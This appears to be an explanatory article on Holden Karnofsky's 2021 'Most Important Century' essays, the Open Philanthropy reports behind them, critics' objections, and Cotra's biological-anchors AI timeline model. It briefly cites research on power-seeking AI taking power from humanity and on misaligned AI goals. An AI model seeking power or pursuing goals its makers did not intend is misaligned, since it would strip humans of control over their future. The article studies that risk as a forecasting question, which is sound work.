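# Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays and their influence on AI safety funders

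## Background: Open Philanthropy, its AI reports and the essays

The "Most Important Century" essays are a series of posts that Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropy executive, published on his blog Cold Takes from July to September 2021. He argues that the 21st century could be the most important in human history, because people may build AI systems that take over the work of advancing science and technology. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker he had co-founded (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025). Its researchers had spent several years on long technical reports about when such AI might arrive and what might follow, and many of the essays restate those reports for a general reader.

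AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Many people who follow its funding think the essays influenced funders more than the reports did. This is plausible but hard to check, partly because Open Philanthropy was making grants on AI risk well before its researchers finished the reports, and Karnofsky wrote the essays later still.

### Karnofsky, Good Ventures and the choice of causes

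Karnofsky came to AI from global health. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld, a colleague at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, such as those that hand out bed nets against malaria or deworming pills for children. In 2012 GiveWell began a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. The partners also wanted to try more speculative giving, and that work grew into Open Philanthropy, which became an independent organisation in June 2017 (Oehlsen, 2024, *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*). Good Ventures remained its main funder.

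In June 2021, weeks before the essays began, Open Philanthropy promoted Alexander Berger to run it jointly with Karnofsky. Karnofsky and Berger write in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that Berger oversaw grants for global health and wellbeing, while Karnofsky oversaw those for "Longtermism", meaning work to make a very long and good future more likely. AI safety was on Karnofsky's side, so he already oversaw the budget that his essays might have been expected to influence. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, and since January 2025 he has worked on safety planning at Anthropic, the AI company that his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded.

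Open Philanthropy's staff start with a sum of money and look for the causes where it will do the most good. In principle, they want the last dollar spent in each field to do equal good, since otherwise they could do more good by moving money between fields. Nobody can measure this directly, so they also judge each problem by the criteria Oehlsen lists: importance (roughly, how many lives it affects and how badly), neglectedness (how little others already spend on it) and tractability (how far extra money would help).

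A researcher can estimate much of the value of a malaria grant from trials and mortality figures, but the value of an AI grant depends almost entirely on beliefs about the future. If machines that can do a scientist's job are two centuries away, spending money today to make them safe is probably poor value, but it could be one of the best uses of money if there is a fair chance of them arriving within twenty years.

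### Why the worldview investigations began

In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, an interview for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky says Open Philanthropy was making very large decisions based on such beliefs without having properly written them down. He calls this situation "very unhealthy". He describes the reasoning as informal conversations, whiteboard sessions and "Google Docs floating around", and says it wasn't rigorous and left sceptics with nothing to examine. Explaining it aloud to outsiders didn't work either, because there was too much to cover before the argument could start.

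Open Philanthropy responded with a programme of long reports, each testing a belief on which large grants depended. Karnofsky announced it in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, under the tentative name "worldview investigations". One belief he gave as an example was that there is a nontrivial likelihood of transformative AI by 2036. Staff would examine the arguments for and against each belief, then publish them in a form that outsiders could understand and criticise. Karnofsky said he would count it a major benefit if the work changed the minds of either his team or its critics. The results also mattered for spending, because in 2018 Open Philanthropy had chosen to hold more of its funds in reserve, and not to enlarge its budgets, until it was surer of its priorities.

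The same review did not settle what form the results should take. Write-ups were the best guess, but Karnofsky also mentioned recorded conversations and summaries of them. The plan did not include a popular essay series, though one would not have been far from what it described.

The work went slowly. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky repeats an assessment from a year earlier that it had been "significantly more challenging than expected". The questions cut across several academic fields and didn't fit the methods of any of them. Analysts had to learn several literatures without becoming expert in any, and had to keep guessing how much time each sub-question deserved. Hiring was hard, and over one year the team added only one person, Tom Davidson. The team had started on a range of questions about AI risk but ended up dropping all except whether there is a strong case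 for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within the next couple of decades. A fuller study of the risks came only after the first reports on timing.

Karnofsky's accounts seem to differ on whether the reports created the belief or recorded it. In the interview, he speaks of taking "this thing that we believed" and writing it up, which puts the belief before the reports. But on the summary page of the series, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he says he was convinced by the team's research and by years of discussion among effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time). Both accounts can be true if the research strengthened a view he already leaned towards. So the fact that Open Philanthropy held the view doesn't show how much effect the reports had.

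### Transformative AI and subjective probability

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Whether a system qualifies depends on its effects, not on whether it resembles a person or consists of one program or many. Other researchers at Open Philanthropy needed something easier to measure. Davidson (2021) writes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that his colleague Ajeya Cotra tied the term to world output growing by about 20 to 30% a year, against an average of about 3% since 1900. In other work, Davidson forecast "artificial general intelligence", meaning programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Karnofsky's essays use their own term, PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". Davidson acknowledges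 that these targets overlap but aren't identical, so when two authors give different odds, they may partly be forecasting different things.

The odds are *subjective probabilities*, which express a person's degree of belief as the odds at which they would bet. Someone who puts an event at 5% thinks five cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. Another person can look at the same evidence and say 1% or 40% without making an arithmetic error. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can check how often it rained on thousands of similar days, but there is no such record for the arrival of transformative AI.

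In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls his own estimate "highly-unstable" and says he mainly hopes to lay out the arguments, not to push a figure. He gives a number anyway because he thinks people can do better than "brute agnosticism", and that anyone who tries to influence the future is betting on it, with or without an explicit forecast. This applies especially to grantmakers, since a foundation that declines to fund AI safety because nobody knows the odds has, in practice, acted as though the odds were low.

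### The reports in order

Open Philanthropy had published six of the seven reports below when the essays began to appear in July 2021. The seventh came out about two years later.

- June 2020, long-run growth. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and found that the economy has tended to grow faster as it has grown larger. Followed forward, the curve reaches infinity around 2047. Roodman treats that as an impossible result from a good fit, and as a sign that such a system is unstable.
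- September 2020, computation in the brain. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and, in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second are enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%.
- September 2020, biological anchors. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI by comparison with brains, genomes and evolution, and then asked when someone could afford it. She later gave her results at the time, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, as roughly 15% by 2036 and even odds by about 2050.
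- March 2021, priors. Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, deliberately ignored how good AI systems were and reasoned from how often comparable research efforts had succeeded. His central estimates for artificial general intelligence were about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.
- April 2021, power-seeking AI. Carlsmith set out a six-premise argument that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5%.
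- June 2021, explosive growth. Davidson asked whether AI could raise growth of the world economy to 30% a year, and gave it at least a 10% chance of happening this century.
- 2023, takeoff speeds. Davidson modelled how quickly AI might pass from doing a modest share of human work to being far beyond human ability. The presenters of 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world* introduced one prediction from his models: a likely thousandfold improvement in AI capabilities within a single year, at some point in the following 15 years.

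Davidson's growth report appeared weeks before the first essay. Cotra's report on timelines, Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and the technical paper behind Roodman's post were still drafts at that point. Cotra had asked readers not to spread hers widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for instance by posting its main graphs on Facebook or Twitter, because it might contain errors and did not yet express Open Philanthropy's institutional view. A year later Karnofsky, the organisation's co-head, had published a summary of it for the general public.

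The takeoff report cannot have been a source for the series. For the speed of change, Karnofsky drew on Roodman's and Davidson's work on growth and some writing from outside Open Philanthropy.

### From reports to essays

In the interview, Karnofsky calls the reports "phenomenal" and recommends them, but concedes that many are dense and technical and that an interested layperson would struggle with them. Cotra's draft runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices, according to *Grokking Bioanchors* by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The full version of Davidson's growth study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, is 95 pages long when printed.

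Besides being long, the reports left readers to work out for themselves why an estimate of the brain's computation, a curve of world output and a set of odds on catastrophe belonged together. Karnofsky says the whole picture was becoming clear in his head but he could not point anyone to a written version, which was driving him crazy. He admits that this "unstrategic" irritation was part of his motive for writing the essays. He also thought that Open Philanthropy was being held back because so few people saw the world as it did.

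On the summary page, Karnofsky says he aims to get more attention for the thesis and more chances of being criticised and changing his mind. Neither aim is an appeal to donors. He comes a little closer to one in the opening "Roadmap" of the PDF edition, Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, where he complains that the possibility gets too little "attention, discussion, or investment", particularly from people who want to improve the world.

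Karnofsky claims almost no originality, and the Roadmap says the posts are often, in effect, summaries of other people's longer analyses. Cold Takes' *Key sources for the "most important century" series* shows most of the borrowing. "This Can't Go On" and "What's the Burden of Proof?" both use Roodman's work, and the latter also uses both of Davidson's 2021 reports. The post on biological anchors condenses Cotra's analysis and draws on Carlsmith's brain estimate, while the post that introduces PASTA draws on Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Cotra also wrote one of the essays, a guest post on why it could be hard to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Karnofsky also drew a good deal on sources outside Open Philanthropy, including the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers.

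Karnofsky condensed individual reports considerably, reducing Cotra's 200-odd pages to about 17 in the PDF of the series. The full PDF still runs past 200 pages with its appendices, several of which cover weak points in the argument. The order of the essays probably helped readers more than the condensing did. The Roadmap lists what each of the 11 posts contributes, every post links to the next, and Karnofsky repeats one diagram throughout so that readers can see where they are.

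Besides the web posts, Karnofsky released the series as audio on the main podcast services, a single PDF, free e-book files and a Kindle edition at $0.99, the lowest price Amazon allowed. The summary page presents the argument in five points, so busy readers can understand it in outline without opening the essays.

Both the reports and the essays went through outside readers before publication. Three academics reviewed Davidson's report on priors and economists commented on his growth report, to judge whether the work was sound. For the essays, Karnofsky thanks his sister, his wife and Hassenfeld for getting through the earliest and "least readable" drafts, and ten "beta readers" for telling him what did and didn't make sense to them. Some of the ten were not newcomers, including Eli Nathan, who had helped with the citations for Davidson's reports, and Berger.

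## The argument of the essays and the main objections

Karnofsky's argument comes down to four claims, and he takes the last to follow from the other three:

1. A civilisation could one day fill the galaxy and stay stable for billions of years.
2. Machines that automate research could bring that civilisation on quickly, rather than after many thousands of years.
3. People will probably build such machines this century.
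4. So people alive now have unusual influence over a vast future, if they can work out which actions would help.

In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky guesses that many people will find a galaxy-wide civilisation plausible if the technology has 100,000 years to develop. People disagree mostly about how quickly it could happen, and that speed is why the argument matters to anyone deciding what to fund now.

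Open Philanthropy's reports support some of these claims much better than others. Most of the research concerns when advanced AI will arrive. Roodman's and Davidson's studies of growth help support the claim about speed, but they deal with economic output, not with settling other planets. Karnofsky supports the claims about a galaxy-wide civilisation, and about the influence people alive now might have over it, with his own essays and work from outside Open Philanthropy, such as *Eternity in Six Hours*, a technical paper on space travel.

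### What "most important" means

*Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, a supplement to the series on Cold Takes, gives the phrase two meanings. In the weaker sense, this is the century in which "humans as we know them" stop being the main force in world events, which makes it the best chance people like us will get to influence whatever takes over. The stronger sense adds that whatever takes over will fill the galaxy with civilisations whose values stay fixed for billions of years. Karnofsky thinks that if someone builds PASTA this century, the weaker claim is at least 50% likely and the stronger one at least 25%.

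In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his August 2021 essay on the burden of proof, Karnofsky puts the chance of PASTA this century at about two-thirds. The weaker claim then has a probability of 2/3 × 1/2, or about 33%, and the stronger 2/3 × 1/4, or about 17%. He gives the range as 15–30%. So by his own estimate, the claim in the series title is probably false. This is easy to miss because the numbers come well into the series and the summary says only that this "could" be the most important century.

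Becker-Kahn, who read drafts of the essays as a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objects that Karnofsky never says what would make one century more important than another. Without a measure of importance, or a test defined independently of this century's prospects, nobody can compare two centuries, and critics can't show that the claim fails. Becker-Kahn also thinks the vagueness makes the essays more persuasive, because readers will accept a vague claim even if they would reject most of its possible precise meanings.

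This is a fair complaint about the title. Karnofsky's two meanings of "most important century" describe events that will either happen or not, but they don't rank centuries. He comes closest to a ranking in a footnote, where he sets aside earlier centuries, which also shaped everything that followed, because their effects on the far future were too chaotic to predict. That suggests he measures importance by how much people can foreseeably influence, which would be a usable criterion, but he doesn't state it.

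Karnofsky also says that he chose the phrase "most important century" largely as a "wake-up call", and that the series would still be "importantly right" if something more remarkable happened five billion years from now. Becker-Kahn suspects that this means Karnofsky never has to establish the main claim. A commenter on an animated version of the series asked what would follow if this turned out to be only the 17th most important century, but the exact ranking would not change most of a funder's decisions about grants.

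### Digital people and lock-in

Karnofsky describes *digital people* to show how strange the long-run future could be. In the *Digital People FAQ* on Cold Takes, he defines them as extremely detailed, realistic computer simulations of specific people. Nobody can make one yet, but in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (July 2021) he says he believes the right kind of technology is "almost certainly feasible".

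He works out the consequences in the essay's final section. Anyone could copy a digital person instantly and speed the copy up, perhaps by thousands or millions of times. Someone with a hard problem could make hundreds of copies of themselves, have each try a different approach, and keep the one that did best. A population that grew this way would need more computers, and could find the materials and energy for them in space. Digital people wouldn't need food or farmland, only somewhere to run their computers, so they could settle other planets much more easily than biological humans.

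*Lock-in* is the idea that such a society could fix who holds power, or which ideology prevails, for billions of years. Karnofsky's example is a community of digital people living in a virtual environment on a server. Their government turns authoritarian, and its leader rewrites the software so that it blocks any attempt to change who holds power, or resets everything to an earlier state. The leader never ages or dies. Outsiders could still destroy the server, but it may be light years away from anyone who would want to. A better government could use the same method to protect human rights for just as long.

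No part of the series has less research behind it than the argument about lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (November 2021), Karnofsky admits that his treatment was "pretty hand-wavy" and that he had no in-depth report to support it. He could point only to informal notes that the physicist Jess Riedel wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. Riedel argues that a society could be made extremely stable through digital error correction, which means keeping several copies of anything important and undoing any change to it. A critic on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's blog, had objected that even a ruler with complete control at home has rivals who might attack, and that this competition could keep societies changing.

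Karnofsky suggests several ways the competition might end. The first country to build PASTA might gain the equivalent of a several-century lead and take over, or the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy. Space settlements might also turn out to be easier to defend than to attack. He doesn't say how likely any of this is. He also argues that lock-in is likely over a long enough period, because a society can lock itself in at any point but can't get out afterwards.

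The argument about time weakens the title's claim that this century is the most important. If lock-in is inevitable but doesn't happen this century, the century when it happens better fits that description. Karnofsky could reply that this century may decide which kind of future follows, including one in which people deliberately prevent lock-in permanently. But a safeguard that lasts for billions of years is itself a kind of lock-in, so this reply won't persuade anyone who doubts that any arrangement could last that long.

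Karnofsky points out that his argument does not depend on permanence. Even if nothing about the future is permanent, this century could still be the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something else. Human extinction would be permanent even if nobody ever created digital people.

### What if AI automates only most of research?

Karnofsky worries more about the possibility that AI could do 99% of the work of advancing science but not the rest, which he discusses in *Weak point in "most important century": full automation* (October 2021). AI systems might propose experiments they couldn't run, or run experiments but fail to get regulators' approval. Even systems that could do everything a scientist does might have to wait for results from the physical world.

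How much the slow steps in research limit AI's effect depends on their share of the total time. Suppose a line of research consists of steps that must be done in order, and AI makes most of them instant but doesn't speed up the rest. If the slow steps now take 1% of the time, a century of progress would take one year. If they take 10%, it would take ten years, and if they take half, fifty. Ten years would still be an upheaval, while fifty would be a big improvement of a more familiar kind. In fields that depend on clinical trials or large machines, the slow steps probably take far more than 1% of the time.

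Karnofsky accepts most of this. He replies in part that AI wouldn't have to automate the whole economy. It might be enough for AI systems to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, because each of these helps to make more of the others. He admits that he hasn't shown this convincingly or spelled out how AI would do each task. He expects closer study to support him, partly because of many conversations in which he judged who was well informed and making sense. He concedes that this basis is less reliable than a detailed account would be.

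In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, Nuño Sempere (2023) raises a related doubt under the heading "AGI, so what?" He suggests that AI might meet a definition precise enough for forecasters to use and still not change the world very much, even if earlier generations would have thought it magic. A forecast of when machines will match human workers therefore supports Karnofsky's argument only if those machines could also set off the explosion in research. Karnofsky recognises this problem in the surveys he cites, since the AI researchers who answered may have had in mind something slightly less powerful than PASTA, with much smaller effects.

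### Karnofsky's answers to disbelief

Many readers will reject the whole idea as absurd before they reach these details. Karnofsky says he was sceptical for years for the same reason, and he wrote three of the essays largely to respond to this objection.

*All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* opens the series by considering alternatives to Karnofsky's view. One is that people will spread through the galaxy, but only after another 100,000 years. On a chart of the galaxy's history, that delay would be smaller than a pixel, and people alive today would still be among the earliest members of an enormous civilisation. Another alternative is that humanity will never spread through the galaxy, for example because space settlement is impossible or because humanity destroys itself first. Karnofsky puts the combined probability of such outcomes at more than 50%, but he thinks being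 almost sure of them would require a strange degree of confidence.

He also appeals to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in a galaxy with so many stars. He favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean we have already got through the most improbable steps towards filling the galaxy. He says that signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind, because they would suggest that whatever stopped other species from expanding will also stop us.

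This argument is a decent reply to anyone who objects only that the idea sounds wild. But the special period it identifies lasts 100,000 years, or a thousand centuries. Becker-Kahn objects to Karnofsky's remark that "in the scheme of things" his view and the 100,000-year view are the same, since the thesis is about this century in particular. Karnofsky does concede that the slower view is less urgent for people alive now. That concession matters a lot for donors, because someone who expected advanced AI in the year 50,000 could sensibly spend nothing on it today.

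In the essay on the burden of proof, Karnofsky considers how likely it is that any one century is the most important. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on the definition. If they last as long again, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, so the chance for any one of them is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance falls below 1 in 10 million. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued along similar lines, and 80,000 Hours lists one of MacAskill's sceptical essays as further reading on its page about the series, *This could be the most important century*.

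Karnofsky replies that our century isn't a random draw, because we live early, only about 10,000 years after technology began building on itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will launch a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years. Each of those 100 centuries then has, on average, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. To raise that to his 15–30%, he needs evidence that is roughly 175 to 430 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. That evidence would have to be strong, but starting from 1 in 10 million would have required a factor in the millions.

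Karnofsky tries to reduce it further by listing ways in which this century already stands out. For example, the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and it can't keep growing at today's rate for more than about another 80 centuries. Becker-Kahn answers that a century can be unusual in one way without being more likely to be unusual in another. Karnofsky would have to show that centuries of fast growth are more likely to produce transformative AI, and his list doesn't show that.

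AI research is less than a century old, so the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort people have ever put into it. Davidson's report on priors uses this to estimate a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2100, or odds of 1 to 4. Karnofsky's estimate is two-thirds, or odds of 2 to 1. To justify the higher estimate, he needs evidence that is only eight times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. The claim that such AI will arrive this century therefore has a fairly light burden of proof, and most of the burden falls on Karnofsky's claims about what will happen afterwards.

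Karnofsky also thinks that people should be open to radical change over several decades, so a well-researched forecast can be credible even if it involves a lot of guesswork. Becker-Kahn finds this backwards, because uncertainty about a date makes both very early and very late dates more plausible, so a forecaster who wants to rule out the late ones needs stronger evidence.

Three weeks later, Karnofsky published *AI Timelines* for readers who would rather wait for the experts. He imagines a sceptic who finds the discussion small, homogeneous and insular, and who wants to be called back when hundreds of specialists have reached a consensus. He agrees with the description but doesn't think it justifies waiting. No profession specialises in forecasting AI, and the question draws on neuroscience, economics, history and philosophy as well as AI. He thinks relying on AI researchers alone would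 be like asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He also argues that a consensus could take decades to form, and that people who always insist on one will never be early to notice anything important.

His other reason for not waiting is that he thinks publicity is the best way to find out whether he is wrong. Open Philanthropy had already commissioned outside reviews of several of its reports, though not Roodman's, and Karnofsky says he believed the hypothesis more strongly afterward. However, each reviewer assessed only one report, not the argument that connects the reports.

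### Long arguments and the people who finish them

Karnofsky considers the possibility that the real experts find the idea too silly to rebut, and hopes that more attention will prompt them to respond. The economist Philip Trammell explains in *But have they engaged with the arguments* why this may not work. People who find the opening arguments weak stop reading, so only those persuaded early hear the later ones. After a few stages of this, nearly everyone who knows the case well believes it, even if most randomly chosen people would not believe it after hearing it all.

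The effect is strongest when an argument has many loose steps. Suppose 1,000 people start a ten-step argument, and 90% of those remaining accept each step. After one step 900 are left, after two 810, and after ten about 349. Those 349 can truthfully say that everyone who followed the argument to the end agrees with it. If they ask the other 651 where they stopped, each will name a step that 90% of the people who reached it accepted. Each objection will therefore look like an individual mistake, even though almost two-thirds of the readers rejected the argument.

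The same arithmetic applies to one person's beliefs. Someone who is 90% confident in each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only 35% confident in the conclusion. At 95% confidence per step, the figure is 60%, and at 80% it is 11%. So people who differ slightly in how generously they judge each step can reach very different conclusions.

Karnofsky is exposed to this problem. In the acknowledgements on Cold Takes, he says that a huge amount of his thinking comes, at least proximately, from Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had all been thinking about advanced AI for years. The commissioned reviews partly guard against the problem, since an economist who has agreed to review a report will presumably keep reading even if the first chapter isn't convincing. But there was no report to review for the claims about digital people and lock-in. Agreement among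 people who know the argument well is therefore weak evidence that it's right, though this doesn't show that it's wrong, and the views of people who gave up early also deserve some weight.

Ten steps at 90% is only an illustration, though, and Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't depend on every step. Some steps also include alternatives, which raise the odds. He expects humans to lose their central place to digital people, misaligned AI, or something else. If three independent routes each had a 30% chance of leading to an outcome, the chance that at least one would lead there would be about 66%.

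A donor can rely on a much shorter argument, that AI may transform the world within a few decades, that this could go very badly, and that money spent now can make a bad outcome less likely. This argument doesn't depend on claims about digital people or settling the galaxy. If each of its three steps had a 90% chance of being true, all three would hold with a probability of 73%, but nobody should assume figures that high here. Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe at only about 5%. A small chance can still justify a grant if the harm would be great enough and the money reduces the risk. A donor who cares mainly about the far future also needs the effects to last, and preventing extinction would have lasting effects even without lock-in.

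### The Call to Vigilance

Karnofsky offers donors the least on the question of whether money helps. In the Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?* he contrasts two views of the problem. People who take the "caution" view mostly fear that someone will build PASTA carelessly or in a rush, so they want to slow down and cooperate. People who take the "competition" view care most about who builds it first, so they may want to help a favoured country or company go faster. The same action can therefore look important on one view and harmful on the other. He fears that people will overrate competition, partly because it's more exciting and more lucrative, but he puts serious weight on both views.

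Karnofsky lists some things that seem worth doing on either view, including technical research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), research into the strategic questions, and building a community of people who take the problem seriously. Donors could pay for all of these, and he links to places that accept donations. But he adds that there is "no easy translation" between money and better odds, and that even $1 trillion sent to the right place wouldn't be enough to stop worrying. He says people first need to take the problem more seriously and understand it better.

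Karnofsky ends the series with *Call to Vigilance* (September 2021) instead of the call to action that normally closes writing about a neglected problem. He tells convinced readers not to rush to "do something" and then move on. He would rather they learned about AI and policy, moved their careers in a relevant direction and got to know others with the same interests. His only immediate request is that they fill in a form about their skills. He explains that in his day job he often needs to find a particular kind of person, perhaps for a vacancy at an organisation that Open Philanthropy funds.

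This makes sense coming from Open Philanthropy, which had money in reserve and needed people, but it makes the series awkward to use with donors. A reader could finish it persuaded that AI is the most important problem in the world and still have no reason to donate. Someone who followed the advice literally might well hold on to their money until more was known. An adviser who passes the essays to a donor also has to explain which organisations need funding, what they would do with it, and why that would reduce the risk.

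A donor who absorbs only part of the argument could even do harm. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), Karnofsky imagines telling a friend that AI could be both enormously powerful and dangerous. The friend takes in only the power, which is easier to grasp, and tries to help the right people build AI first. A rich friend might do that by investing in an AI company.

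Karnofsky has since become much less hesitant about what people can do. After joining Anthropic, he said in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that AI safety now has plenty of concrete, useful work for people with almost any skills. This updates the career advice, but donors can't use it to work out how much safety a given sum will buy.

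## Timelines: from the biological anchors report to a short forecast

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky calls the method in Cotra's biological anchors report the biggest influence on his thinking about when transformative AI might arrive, apart from his trust in other people's judgement. His essays present the resulting forecast as three probabilities. Cotra's own forecast came from a model with many inputs, and the input she had studied least has since turned out to be badly wrong.

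### How much computation training would take

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 methods, and then estimates when anyone could afford that much.

Cotra begins with the human brain, which has up to about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, each firing roughly once a second. If one firing is equivalent to about one FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Scott Alexander's 2022 guide to the model, *Biological Anchors* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that Carlsmith's report on the brain, which Cotra used, allowed for anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times as much as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, because human designs are often less efficient than natural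 ones.

That is only the cost of running the model. To train it, developers have to show it an enormous number of examples and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as it goes. Cotra's formula for the total is, in simplified form:

training FLOP = F × H × N

Here F is the computation needed to run the model for one second, H is the "horizon" in seconds, and N is the number of examples. The horizon is how long the model has to work before its trainers can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one that runs a company might not get it for years. Doubling the number of parameters in the model raises N by roughly 70 to 75%.

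Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thinks anything from one second to several years is plausible. Short horizons would be enough if training is mostly a matter of learning to predict what comes next. Long ones might be necessary if the AI must be able to master new skills efficiently, since a person can take months to learn one. She therefore runs the calculation for three ranges. With a typical horizon of 32 seconds and about 30 trillion examples, the total is 10¹⁶ × 32 × (3 × 10¹³), or about 10³¹ FLOP. A horizon of nine hours raises it to 3 × 10³⁴, and a horizon of a year to 10³⁸.

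Cotra adds three other comparisons, or "anchors". The smallest is based on a human lifetime. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach full productivity, and at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second the brain performs 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. This is only about ten times what DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft.

Cotra doubts that training could take so little computation. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had already been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and babies may be born with knowledge that a machine would have to learn. So she multiplies the figure by about 1,000. She also reasons that if only slightly more computation than AlphaStar's were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI and made a fortune. She rules out anything below AlphaStar's total and discounts amounts up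 to 10²⁷, which moves the middle of her estimate to 10²⁸.

For the genome anchor, she assumes a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but needs feedback over years. For the evolution anchor, she adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. She treats the average ancestor as a tiny worm and gets 10²⁵ FLOP a second for 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

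| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
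| Evolution | All animal brains in history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements of how likely each anchor is to be about right. If none of them is about right, she assumes that nobody will build transformative AI this century. The distribution around each median is also very wide, often spanning ten or more orders of magnitude.

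### From computation to dates

Cotra forecast three trends that would make these amounts of computation affordable. One dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached about 1% of a leading country's GDP.

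Under the medium-horizon anchor, training would take 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which at 2020 prices would cost 3 × 10¹⁷ dollars, or 300 quadrillion, far more than all the wealth in the world. If the price of computation and the amount needed both halve every two and a half years, each will have halved ten times by 2045, and the cost will have fallen by a factor of about a million, to $300 billion. An economy of $20 trillion that grows by 3% a year would by then be worth about $42 trillion, and 1% of that is $420 billion. On these assumptions, someone could first afford the training run in about 2045.

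Cotra uses a distribution for each anchor's requirement instead of a single number. For each year, she multiplies the chance that each anchor's requirement is affordable by the anchor's weight, then adds up the results. If there were a 60% chance that the short-horizon amount was affordable in some year and a 20% chance for the medium-horizon amount, those two anchors, with weights of 0.2 and 0.3, would contribute 0.2 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 18 percentage points. The total is about 15% for 2036 and passes 50% in the early 2050s.

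Strictly, these are the odds that someone could afford the computation, not that anyone will have built the AI. Cotra didn't model events that might halt AI research, such as governments agreeing to stop it, but she said the results were close to her overall view at the time.

### The prior and the survey

Davidson's report on priors gives much later dates. The simplest such prior comes from Laplace's rule of succession, by which a project that has failed for n years has a 1 in n + 2 chance of succeeding in the next. When Karnofsky wrote, researchers had been trying to build AI for 65 years, since 1956, so the rule gives a chance of 1 in 67 for the following year and about 19% over the 15 years to 2036. But the rule also implies that AI had an even chance of success in its first year, which is absurd, so Davidson uses the record of comparable research to set the starting chance much lower.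 He also counts researchers and computation as measures of effort. These changes bring his central estimate for 2036 down to 8%.

Karnofsky also used the survey of 352 AI researchers, whose answers implied about a 20% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. However, the surveyors worded the question slightly differently for a minority of respondents, who gave dates decades later. This suggests that the researchers probably didn't have settled views, and Karnofsky accepts that they don't seem to have thought very hard about the question.

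### Karnofsky's three numbers

In his essay *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky combines all this into one forecast: more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

| Forecast | By 2036 | By about 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, as Karnofsky summarises them | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
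| Priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | more than 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

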